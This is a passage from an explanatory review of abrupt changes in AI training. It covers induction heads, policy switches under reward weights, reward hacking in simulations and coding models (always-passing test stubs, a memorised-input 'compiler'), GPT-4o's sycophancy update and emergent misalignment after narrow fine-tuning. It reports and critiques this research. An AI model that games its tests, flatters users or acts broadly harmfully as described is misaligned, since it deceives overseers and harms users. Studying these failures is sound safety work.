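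The mechanism has two steps. A head in an early layer attends to the preceding token, so every position carries information about the token before it. A head in a later layer then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token found there. The first step is the copying that Lavie and colleagues analysed. Each head is of little use for this purpose without the other, much as increasing one small weight in the product of weights has almost no effect while the others are small.

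In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for abrupt changes in 50 training runs of the Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, as in *PolyPythias*. One task was to complete the second copy of a string that had already appeared in the prompt. All 20 runs at the two largest sizes learned it, while some of the smaller models never did. The timing varied from seed to seed, but larger models learned the task earlier on average.

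In the plotted run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between two checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this jump, but probability can also make a steady change look sudden. With two possible answers, if the correct one's lead in logits, the model's raw scores, rises steadily from −4 to 4, its probability goes from 2% to 98%, with most of the rise in the middle.

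In the more informative experiment, they took each attention head's pattern from the first checkpoint that had the ability and imposed it on the same head in the previous checkpoint, leaving the rest of that model unchanged. They then selected the 16 heads for which this most increased the probability of the correct answer. Imposing all 16 patterns together recovered most of the earlier checkpoint's missing performance.

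In the string task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the preceding token and another to the token to be copied. Before that, both had spread their attention almost evenly. The same intervention worked for three other abilities: finishing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

This is causal evidence that attention patterns were what the model still lacked just before the ability appeared. It does not show that everything else had been ready for long, because the earlier checkpoint was at most 1,000 steps behind. The paper also chose the heads by the same measure it then reported, which favours a large effect. Each test used a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so the average score over many prompts would rise more gradually than the probability for any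 one of them.

The researchers tested the idea more directly on artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In one, each output bit depended on some of the input bits, and the network had to learn which ones. The loss fell in a series of abrupt drops, and the one they examined came when two attention heads jointly learned the inputs for one output bit. When each output depended on eight of 16 input bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct inputs, it learned the task in under 1,000.

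In another task, each cell in a row changed according to its immediate neighbours. The network's loss took longer to start falling on longer rows, and at 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the correct attention bias, the loss started falling after about 100 steps at every length. Context length can therefore determine whether a network learns the same rule within a given number of steps. A longer run might raise the row length at which learning fails, just as it might move the lower boundary of weight decay in grokking.

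Random learning times could also produce the two groups that Zhao and colleagues found. If training stops at a fixed step, some runs will have learned the pattern by then and others will not. If, for illustration, learning times were distributed like radioactive decay times, a larger model that learned 1.8 times as fast would raise the success rate from 40% to 60%. This explanation fits the Pythia results better than the addition task, where the networks trained until they had converged on their training data.

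Michaud and colleagues hypothesize that a language model learns a very large number of small skills, each suddenly but at different times, so that its overall loss falls smoothly. This would explain how abrupt learning can coexist with smooth scaling laws. Baherwani and colleagues see their results as support for this hypothesis, but they tested only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Whether more complex abilities appear in the same way is still an open question.

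### Is "emergence" the right word?

Krakauer and colleagues object to the way this literature uses the term. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it allows a much shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. Engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without following individual molecules. Nothing in this definition requires the property to appear suddenly or to surprise anyone. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

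- **Scaling:** adding more of the same parts produces a new organisation.
- **Criticality:** the system reorganises abruptly, as at a phase transition.
- **Compression:** the system uses a simplified internal representation.
- **Novel bases:** it finds a small set of building blocks that describe the regularities in its data.
- **Generalisation:** abilities from one task help with different ones.

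A jump in a benchmark score establishes none of these, because the score doesn't measure what happens inside the network. The paper compares such a jump to a program that works only when its last piece is in place. The program improves suddenly when that piece is added, but the programmer put it there. Training likewise adjusts every weight to fit a huge body of text, whereas a crystal's order arises from simple interactions between nearly identical parts.

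They also doubt the comparison with physical phase transitions, because "scale" combines the amount and content of the training data with the number of weights, while temperature is a single quantity. This is a fair criticism of comparisons between GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM. It is weaker when researchers vary one number and keep everything else fixed, as Zhao and colleagues did with the number of layers.

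The later Pythia experiments supply some of the internal evidence called for in the critique. A short description of an induction head predicts what the model will do with a repeated phrase. But the formation of an induction head is a local change, well short of a reorganisation of the whole network. The dispute over the word also doesn't settle whether abilities appear abruptly, which is a question of measurement.

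### Which jumps the studies establish

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things:

| Study | Runs behind the main result | What changes abruptly | What changes gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | one model per size | benchmark scores, over wide gaps in size | loss on correct answers, in six tasks |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | one model per size | all-or-nothing scores | number of wrong tokens |
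| Du and colleagues | one long run at each of three sizes | the slope of the score, at a loss of about 2.2 | the score itself |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 to 250 seeds per setting | the most common outcome | usually the proportion of successful runs |
| Baherwani and colleagues | ten seeds per size | the probability of one answer during training | the average time needed to learn, as models grow |

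*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise finds that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. Notably, runs with different random seeds can still fall into separate groups. These seed experiments are the best evidence that networks can differ abruptly in what they have learned. They also show that two runs of the same size can differ in this way, so a jump from one model to the next doesn't necessarily mark a critical size.

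None of the five studies tested whether its transition sharpens as the system grows, so none establishes a phase transition in the physicist's sense. There are also no repeated runs of large models. Two studies varied the random seed, but their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and for that model the seed changed only two layers of an already trained network.

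## Reward settings and the switch to unintended behaviour

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score is called the reward, and the system's rule for choosing actions in each situation is called its policy. A reward usually combines several things the developer wants, each with its own weight. A slight change to one weight can make a very different policy earn the most reward.

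### Why the best policy can jump

Suppose a delivery robot has two possible policies. Policy A scores 8 on speed and 8 on safety, while policy B scores 12 on speed and 1 on safety. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the rewards are

A: 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

B: 12w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 11w

B has the higher reward once w passes 7/11, or about 0.636. At w = 0.63, A's reward is higher, at 8 to B's 7.93, and the robot's safety score is 8. At w = 0.64, B's reward is higher, at 8.04 to A's 8, and the safety score is 1. The reward of the best policy barely changes, so a developer who watches only the total reward would miss the switch. Similarly, the lowest loss of the three-layer product had only a kink where the product's output jumped.

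Safety drops abruptly because there is no good compromise between A and B. If a third policy scored 10 on speed and 5.5 on safety, it would be best for w between 0.56 and 0.69, and safety would fall in two smaller steps. With many such compromises, safety would fall almost smoothly. But a policy that scored 10 on speed and 4 on safety would not be best at any weight, because it is worse than the average of A and B.

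Xu (2025) proved a general version of this in *The Policy Cliff*. If several actions tie for best in some situation, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can change which of them the best policy takes, while the highest achievable reward changes only slightly. Ties are common in language models because many rewards depend only on whether the final answer is right. All the ways of reaching a right answer then earn the same reward, and a small extra term in the reward determines which is best.

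Developers can use this deliberately. In an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck that Xu cites, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token the reasoning ran over or under a requested length. This reward was enough to teach a model to control the length of its reasoning.

Xu also tested the idea on a model with 72 billion parameters, using separate reward models (networks that score answers) for safety, human values and general questions. Slightly modifying the safety reward model noticeably changed the results on safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Xu does not say how large the modification to the reward model was. The experiment compares single trained models, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

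### How randomness softens the switch

A policy can also choose between actions at random. Tossing a coin between A and B gives average scores of 10 and 4.5, but its average reward is halfway between the rewards of A and B, so it never beats the better of the two. Randomness makes the switch less abrupt only if training favours keeping some of it.

One way to do this is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions. If the bonus has strength α, the best policy chooses B with probability

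1 / (1 + e^(−(11w − 7)/α))

where 11w − 7 is B's lead in reward. With α = 1, this probability rises from 10% at w = 0.44 to 90% at w = 0.84. With α = 0.1, it does so between 0.62 and 0.66. The change is a crossover whose width is proportional to α, which acts like a temperature.

Xu proved that an entropy bonus always makes the policy respond smoothly to the reward, but a small change in the reward can still change the policy a lot. If no reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any action changes by at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)), where α is the weight on the entropy bonus and γ measures how much future rewards count. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a change of 0.01 in the reward to shift a probability by up to 50 percentage points.

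Language-model training more often uses a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

probability of an answer ∝ (its probability in the starting model) × e^(reward/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Suppose the starting model chooses B once in 1,000 times and β is 0.1. The probability of B is then 0.4% at w = 0.65, 52% at w = 0.70 and 99.6% at w = 0.75. The penalty makes the switch more gradual and moves it to a higher weight. At w = 0.65, B already earns more reward, but it is so rare that a short test could miss it.

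The penalty β is also a control parameter. With w fixed at 0.70, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the probability of B from 3% to 52%, and halving it again raises the probability to 99.9%.

### Reward hacking

If the developer cares equally about speed and safety, the true reward is 8 for A and 6.5 for B. A reward with w = 0.65 is then a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Switching from A to B raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, including cases of reward hacking, and argue that large pre-trained models can make such failures worse.

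Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies that it and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room.

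Randomised policies remove this protection. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the second proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher although it cleans less. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every randomised policy is possible, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The theorem does not show that training will lead to hacking.

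### Larger networks and the highway merge

The founding experiment on when hacking appears is by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, and measured the true reward. In five cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five the fall was abrupt:

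| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 policy | too little weight on health | no | no |
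| COVID-19 policy | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Atari game | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Atari game | penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Blood glucose control | medical risk in place of cost | yes | no |

In the best-known case, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. A neural network controls the acceleration of some cars, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The rest follow a standard model of human driving. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars.

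Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed highway traffic, while larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars drive along the highway at 20 metres per second, and letting one more car in slows everyone to 18. If that car stays stopped on the ramp instead, the average speed of the 20 cars is 19 rather than 18. But its passengers never arrive, so the average commute becomes much longer.

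Stopping on the ramp earned a higher proxy reward throughout, but only the larger networks learned to do it. The set of policies a network could learn changed with network size, while the reward weights stayed the same, so this switch is different from the one at w = 7/11.

Behaviour changed similarly in the COVID-19 simulation. The proxy reward included public health and the economy but left out political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but a real government might face unrest if it imposed restrictions for no obvious reason.

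Other measures of ability besides size also mattered. When Pan and colleagues gave a traffic-control model of fixed size finer control over acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In one Atari task, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. Checking that the proxy normally moves with the true reward would have missed most of these problems, because the two were positively correlated in every case except the highway merge with average speed as the proxy.

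They also tested automatic detectors that compare a network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector did about as well as random guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

The evidence for abruptness is weaker than the evidence for reward hacking. The number of parameters varied by two to four orders of magnitude, so these were not small changes. Pan and colleagues averaged the true reward over several simulated runs of each trained network, but they do not report training networks of the same size with different random seeds. A chance difference between two training runs could therefore look like an abrupt change at a critical size, as in the experiments on emergent capabilities.

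### Reward hacking in language models

More recent experiments track reward hacking as language models train, usually on programming tasks where automatic tests supply the reward. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using 33 combinations of settings. In one set of tasks, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version that always passed. In the other set, a model could memorise the answers to a few visible examples.

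Here, the onset of hacking means the first training step at which at least half of the model's outputs hack the reward. Some models that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach this point, so the onset did not depend only on the initial rate of hacking.

The researchers used a simulator to help choose four orders for the problems. These delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 97% compared with four simpler orders, which included a random order and one with easy problems first. Hacking took over earlier with easy problems first than with many other orders, possibly because correct answers are rare on the hard problems at the end, so hacks face less competition for reward.

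Generating more answers per problem can also make hacking start earlier, because training can reinforce a hack only after the model has produced one. If a model hacks in 0.1% of its answers, a batch of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a hack, and a batch of 64 has a 6.2% chance.

The onset varied widely between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the typical onset in five others with the same settings, the estimate was off by 24% on average. The simulator, which they fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, was off by only 11%.

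Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that hacking can fade before it takes over. For about the first ten steps, their models tried to cheat on programming problems and failed. They then went back to solving the problems properly until about step 25, when they began to cheat successfully with a different strategy. The pattern recurred with five random seeds in both models. A developer who checked such a run at step 20 could easily conclude that the problem had gone away.

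A model's earlier training can determine whether it starts hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After further training on data that included examples of hacking, models that still almost never hacked at first learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two of them reached rates of 80 to 90%. In the three small models, hacking started earlier when a larger share of the data contained hacking. This fits the formula that includes the starting probability, in which a rare action needs a much larger lead in reward than a common one.

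In all these experiments, the rapid change happens during a run with fixed settings, which makes it more like grokking than a phase transition. A steady shift in the model's raw scores would also look abrupt when plotted as a percentage of outputs, as it did for the repeated strings. But most developers stop training after a fixed number of steps. If they stop at step 150, a change in settings that moves the onset of hacking from step 160 to step 140 determines whether the finished model mostly hacks.

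*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, suggests a more gradual pattern. It gives agents 30 programming tasks, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combine the features. Its measure of reward hacking is the gap between the two pass rates. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, with wide scatter around the trend.

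Weaker models had larger gaps, the reverse of the pattern in the highway merge, but the two results measure different things. The gap includes cheating, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs, but it also includes honest failures to make the parts of a program work together, which are probably more common in weaker models.

### A sweep of the β setting

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. People or another model have marked one answer in each pair as better. For each answer, let g be the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability in the starting model. The loss for a pair is

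−ln σ(β·(g_better − g_worse))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training lowers this loss by making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The β is the same as in the formula for the best policy.

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three models of about 7 billion parameters at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 steps. The order parameter was the model's score on short test questions, or probes. A probe's score is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, adjusted for length, so a positive score means the model gives the right answer a higher probability after that adjustment.

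In one of the models, Mistral-7B, the average score on logic probes was positive only in a narrow band:

| β | Average logic score |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | −0.33 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 |

Training also changed there, with step-to-step fluctuations in how strongly the model separated better from worse answers falling by 37% between 0.008 and 0.009. The other two models had no such band. LLaMA-2-7B did badly on the logic probes throughout, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly.

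The band is weak evidence for a phase transition. The table comes from a single seed, and other seeds gave scores with the opposite sign near the edges of the band. Across five seeds at β = 0.006, the standard deviation of the logic score was about 0.13, nearly as large as the highest score in the band. Pollanen regards this spread as a sign of a nearby transition, which is reasonable in physics, but a spread this large also means that a single sweep can produce a band by chance.

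There were also only three logic probes. Mistral got one right and another wrong at every setting. It got the third right only at β = 0.001, a setting outside the band where the average score was −0.65. At every other setting, including inside the band, it got just one probe right. The average crossed zero without any change in which answers the model preferred.

Pollanen also tested for hysteresis by bringing models to the same β along two paths. One group of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. The logic score averaged +0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second, and it was lower in the second for all five seeds (p = 0.032, paired t-test). But the second group also trained for twice as long. Without a third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01, the extra training could explain the difference just as well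 as the path could.

### Which way β pushes

Pollanen describes a larger β as more "alignment pressure" and concludes that too much of it damages reasoning. In the standard derivation, however, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and an infinite β would leave it unchanged.

The slope of the DPO loss contains a factor of β, so with plain gradient descent a larger β would make the model change faster at first. But Pollanen used AdamW, which scales each step to the recent size of the slopes and so largely cancels this factor.

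The reported preference margins, which rise from 1.4 at β = 0.0005 to 8.3 at β = 0.1, suggest the same. If the margin is the quantity inside σ in the standard loss, it already includes β, and dividing by β gives 2,800 and 83. The models trained with the smallest β would then have moved much further from their starting point than those trained with β = 0.1. Whether the margin includes β affects the explanation in terms of excessive pressure, but not the measured probe scores.

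An earlier sweep agrees with the standard reading. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models at five values of β and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions:

| β | Model based on Mistral | Model based on LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| no DPO training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
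| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | unusable output |

Weakening the penalty generally helped, up to a point. For the model based on LLaMA 2, halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 pushed the score below that of the untrained model, and halving it again ruined the output. Yet the share of test pairs in which this model gave the better answer a higher probability kept rising as β fell, from 46% at β = 0.1 to 68% at β = 0.005. A developer who watched only this measure would have chosen the broken model. The tested values of β are a factor of two or more apart, so the table does not show whether the collapse is a sharp transition or a steep decline.

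### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in rewards also caused a visible failure in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

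According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

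Testing changes separately can miss such an effect. Suppose the delivery robot's weight on speed is 0.60 and two proposed changes would each raise it by 0.02. Either change alone raises the weight to 0.62, where policy A is still best, but both together raise it to 0.64, where policy B is best.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

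The episode shows that changes a developer expects to be subtle can have a large effect in combination, but it does not establish a phase transition. OpenAI reports no measurements of sycophancy at intermediate reward settings, so the model could have switched abruptly at some critical weight or become steadily more sycophantic with each change.

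## Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Training much narrower than the GPT-4o update can also change a model's behaviour broadly. In experiments since 2025, brief training on one narrow kind of flawed example has changed a model's answers on subjects absent from the examples.

Developers call such extra training fine-tuning. They take a finished model and continue gradient descent on a small set of examples, usually to teach it a task or a style. Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers keep the weights fixed and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. The smallest adapter, of rank 1, consists of two lists of numbers, a and b, and changes the layer's output from Wx to

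Wx + s·(a·x)·b

where s is a fixed scale. The product a·x measures how strongly the input resembles the pattern a, and the adapter adds a matching amount of b. It can therefore push the output along only one direction. If W is a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, it holds 25 million numbers and the adapter 10,000. An adapter of rank 32 has 32 such pairs of lists.

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

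Discussions of broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning often conflate three claims: that the misbehaviour occurs, that it appears abruptly during training, and that a small change in the data determines whether it occurs. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the other two.

### Does the broad effect occur?

Most studies measure misalignment in a similar way. The researchers ask the fine-tuned model a few open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sample many answers to each. A second language model, the judge, rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above 50. The coherence rule is meant to exclude nonsense from models damaged by fine-tuning.

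Betley and colleagues also trained two controls, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). In one, the replies to the same requests contained secure code. In the other, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause it. But when Dubiński and colleagues made the questions resemble the training requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on the second control's data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

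Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They used three random seeds per dataset. Fine-tuning on correct answers in the same fields did not cause the effect. It was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing that training cannot fully explain it.

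The largest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, among them deception, discrimination and flattery. For each dataset, they left out items on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a misbehaviour, their measure is

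(r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

so a rise from 10% to 55% counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Matched controls, trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, stayed near zero.

The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the adapter more than the model, because most of the model's layers use an unusual design that the adapters only partly reached. Ministral's high figure is also hard to interpret, because the model lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, and a less able model can score worse without being more inclined to do harm. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

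The measured size of the effect also depends heavily on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers with different judges and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data, and the rate was 5.9% for unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for crude toilet humour. So a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that harmful content in the training data caused the misalignment.

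The standard questions can also miss the effect. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models fine-tuned on insecure code. The average rate of misbehaviour was 0.00 on the eight questions most studies use, but their larger test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

Even so, there is strong evidence that the broad effect occurs. Several independent groups have produced it in many models, and the matched controls mostly lack it. How often it occurs is much less certain, and some models hardly show it.

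### Does it arrive abruptly?

The claim of an abrupt change comes mainly from Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. To get cases simple enough to analyse, they fine-tuned models on new datasets of harmful advice, and produced broad misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67% in earlier work. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause the misalignment, so they could follow one learned direction through training. They report a "phase change" at which the adapter learns the direction that causes misalignment. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper that draws on this result, this happens within a narrow window of training steps.

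The sign of this change is a sudden rotation. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, who repeated the measurement, describe how it works:

1. Save the adapter's vector v every few training steps. They saved it every five.
2. For each step t, subtract the current vector from the one five steps earlier and from the one five steps later. This gives two arrows, one pointing back along the path of training and one pointing forward.
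3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

   cosine = (v_{t−5} − v_t)·(v_{t+5} − v_t) / (product of the arrows' lengths)

4. Ignore steps where the vector has barely moved, because the direction of a tiny movement is mostly noise.

If the vector moves in a straight line, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. An abrupt rotation appears on the graph as a narrow peak.

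The cosine detects turns in the path the vector takes during training, not changes in the direction the vector points. A vector that moves in a straight line from (−5, 1) to (5, 1) ends up pointing almost the opposite way, yet the cosine stays at −1 throughout. A peak can also appear when learning merely slows down, because each five-step movement combines a steady drift with random noise from the batches. With thousands of weights, the cosine is close to −1 while the drift dominates, about −0.5 when drift and noise are equally large, and about 0 when the drift stops. A peak is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition unless the model's behaviour changes at the same time.

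Rao and colleagues checked for this in July 2026, using Qwen2.5-14B. They had 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In one series they trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, for about 700 steps each. In another they started with safe answers instead. They used adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. During training they asked the model eight standard questions, 50 times each, and scored the answers with the usual cut-offs.

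The broad misalignment returned soon after training on risky answers began. The rotation measure also peaked near step 200 of the first phase, but the peak did not line up with the change in the misalignment rate. In later phases the measure had no isolated peak. It rose and fell many times, with swings that grew from phase to phase, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned. The size of the gradients gave no clear signal either, apart from a spike near step 200 that the researchers consider spurious.

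This is a serious challenge to the rotation as a general marker of misalignment, but the study covers one model and reports no repeat runs with different seeds. The mismatch it reports is between the rotation of the rank-1 adapter and the behaviour of the rank-32 adapter. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* also cites a 2025 finding by Arnold and Lörch that behaviour changes well after the training slopes peak, so the two could be linked without coinciding. A better test would train with many seeds and check whether the runs that rotate earlier also misbehave earlier.

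The same experiment shows that a dataset can easily create the appearance of hysteresis, in which a system's behaviour depends on its history. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned even when Rao and colleagues trained it on risky answers again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned a second time.

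Wang and colleagues had also reported a fast recovery. After 35 steps of training on secure code, the misalignment rate of their GPT-4o model fell to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The length result does not refute this, because the model and data were different, but it means that anyone who measures recovery should match the lengths of the answers first.

Other evidence points to a gradual change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) plotted misalignment against the loss on the narrow training task. In most cases misalignment rose smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as the loss fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule made no meaningful difference to misalignment at a given loss. These results suggest that misalignment grows along with ordinary learning of the task, although it could still jump suddenly during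 training, since the loss dropped quickly in some runs.

The misbehaviour has therefore not been shown to appear abruptly. Some adapters do seem to change direction sharply during training, but it is unclear how often this happens or whether it regularly coincides with a change in behaviour. Even a confirmed jump would be a change within a single training run, like grokking.

### Can a small change in the data decide it?

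The most direct test for a critical share of flawed examples is to vary that share. Wang and colleagues did this with a fixed total of 6,000 examples. They found misalignment once subtly wrong health advice made up 25% of the data. Insecure code had to make up 75%, and even then the effect was mild, so no single critical share applies to every kind of flawed data.

The onset may also look sharper than it is, because the misalignment score uses a strict cut-off, which can hide the early part of a gradual change, as exact-match scores on arithmetic can. The researchers tracked an internal feature that is normally active on the speech of morally dubious characters. When 5% of the examples were flawed, the feature's activity had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero.

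The contents of the rest of the data also matter. Wang and colleagues had mixed insecure code with secure code, while Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code in the latter mix, the misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The two studies used different graders, so their rates are not strictly comparable.

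GPT-4o gave misaligned answers much more often when the questions resembled the training context, but the rate depended little on the share of insecure code, at 22.3% with a 20% share and 25.0% with 90%. The average over all questions hides less regular patterns on individual questions. On some, misaligned answers appeared abruptly beyond a certain share of insecure code. On others, they were most common at an intermediate share and then declined. This rise and fall was tested with six seeds at each of three shares, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

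The form of the examples can matter as much as their number. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as computer code, and insecure code as advice. The code versions caused on average 52.5% less misalignment than the advice or chat versions. In the example they print, the advice version adds an argument that the security flaw is harmless, so the content is not quite the same, although they describe it as unchanged.

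Fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment even when the training content is correct. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the answers users rated highest and one with the answers they rated lowest. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. Some harmful examples also have more influence than others, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the most influential ones differ from model to model.

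So properties of the data that a developer might consider superficial can change the outcome a great deal. But most of these experiments made large changes to the data, either altering every example in a dataset or changing the mixture by tens of percentage points. None found a narrow critical value like the one between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies, though the individual questions on which behaviour changed abruptly would be a good place to look for one.

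### Why narrow training spreads

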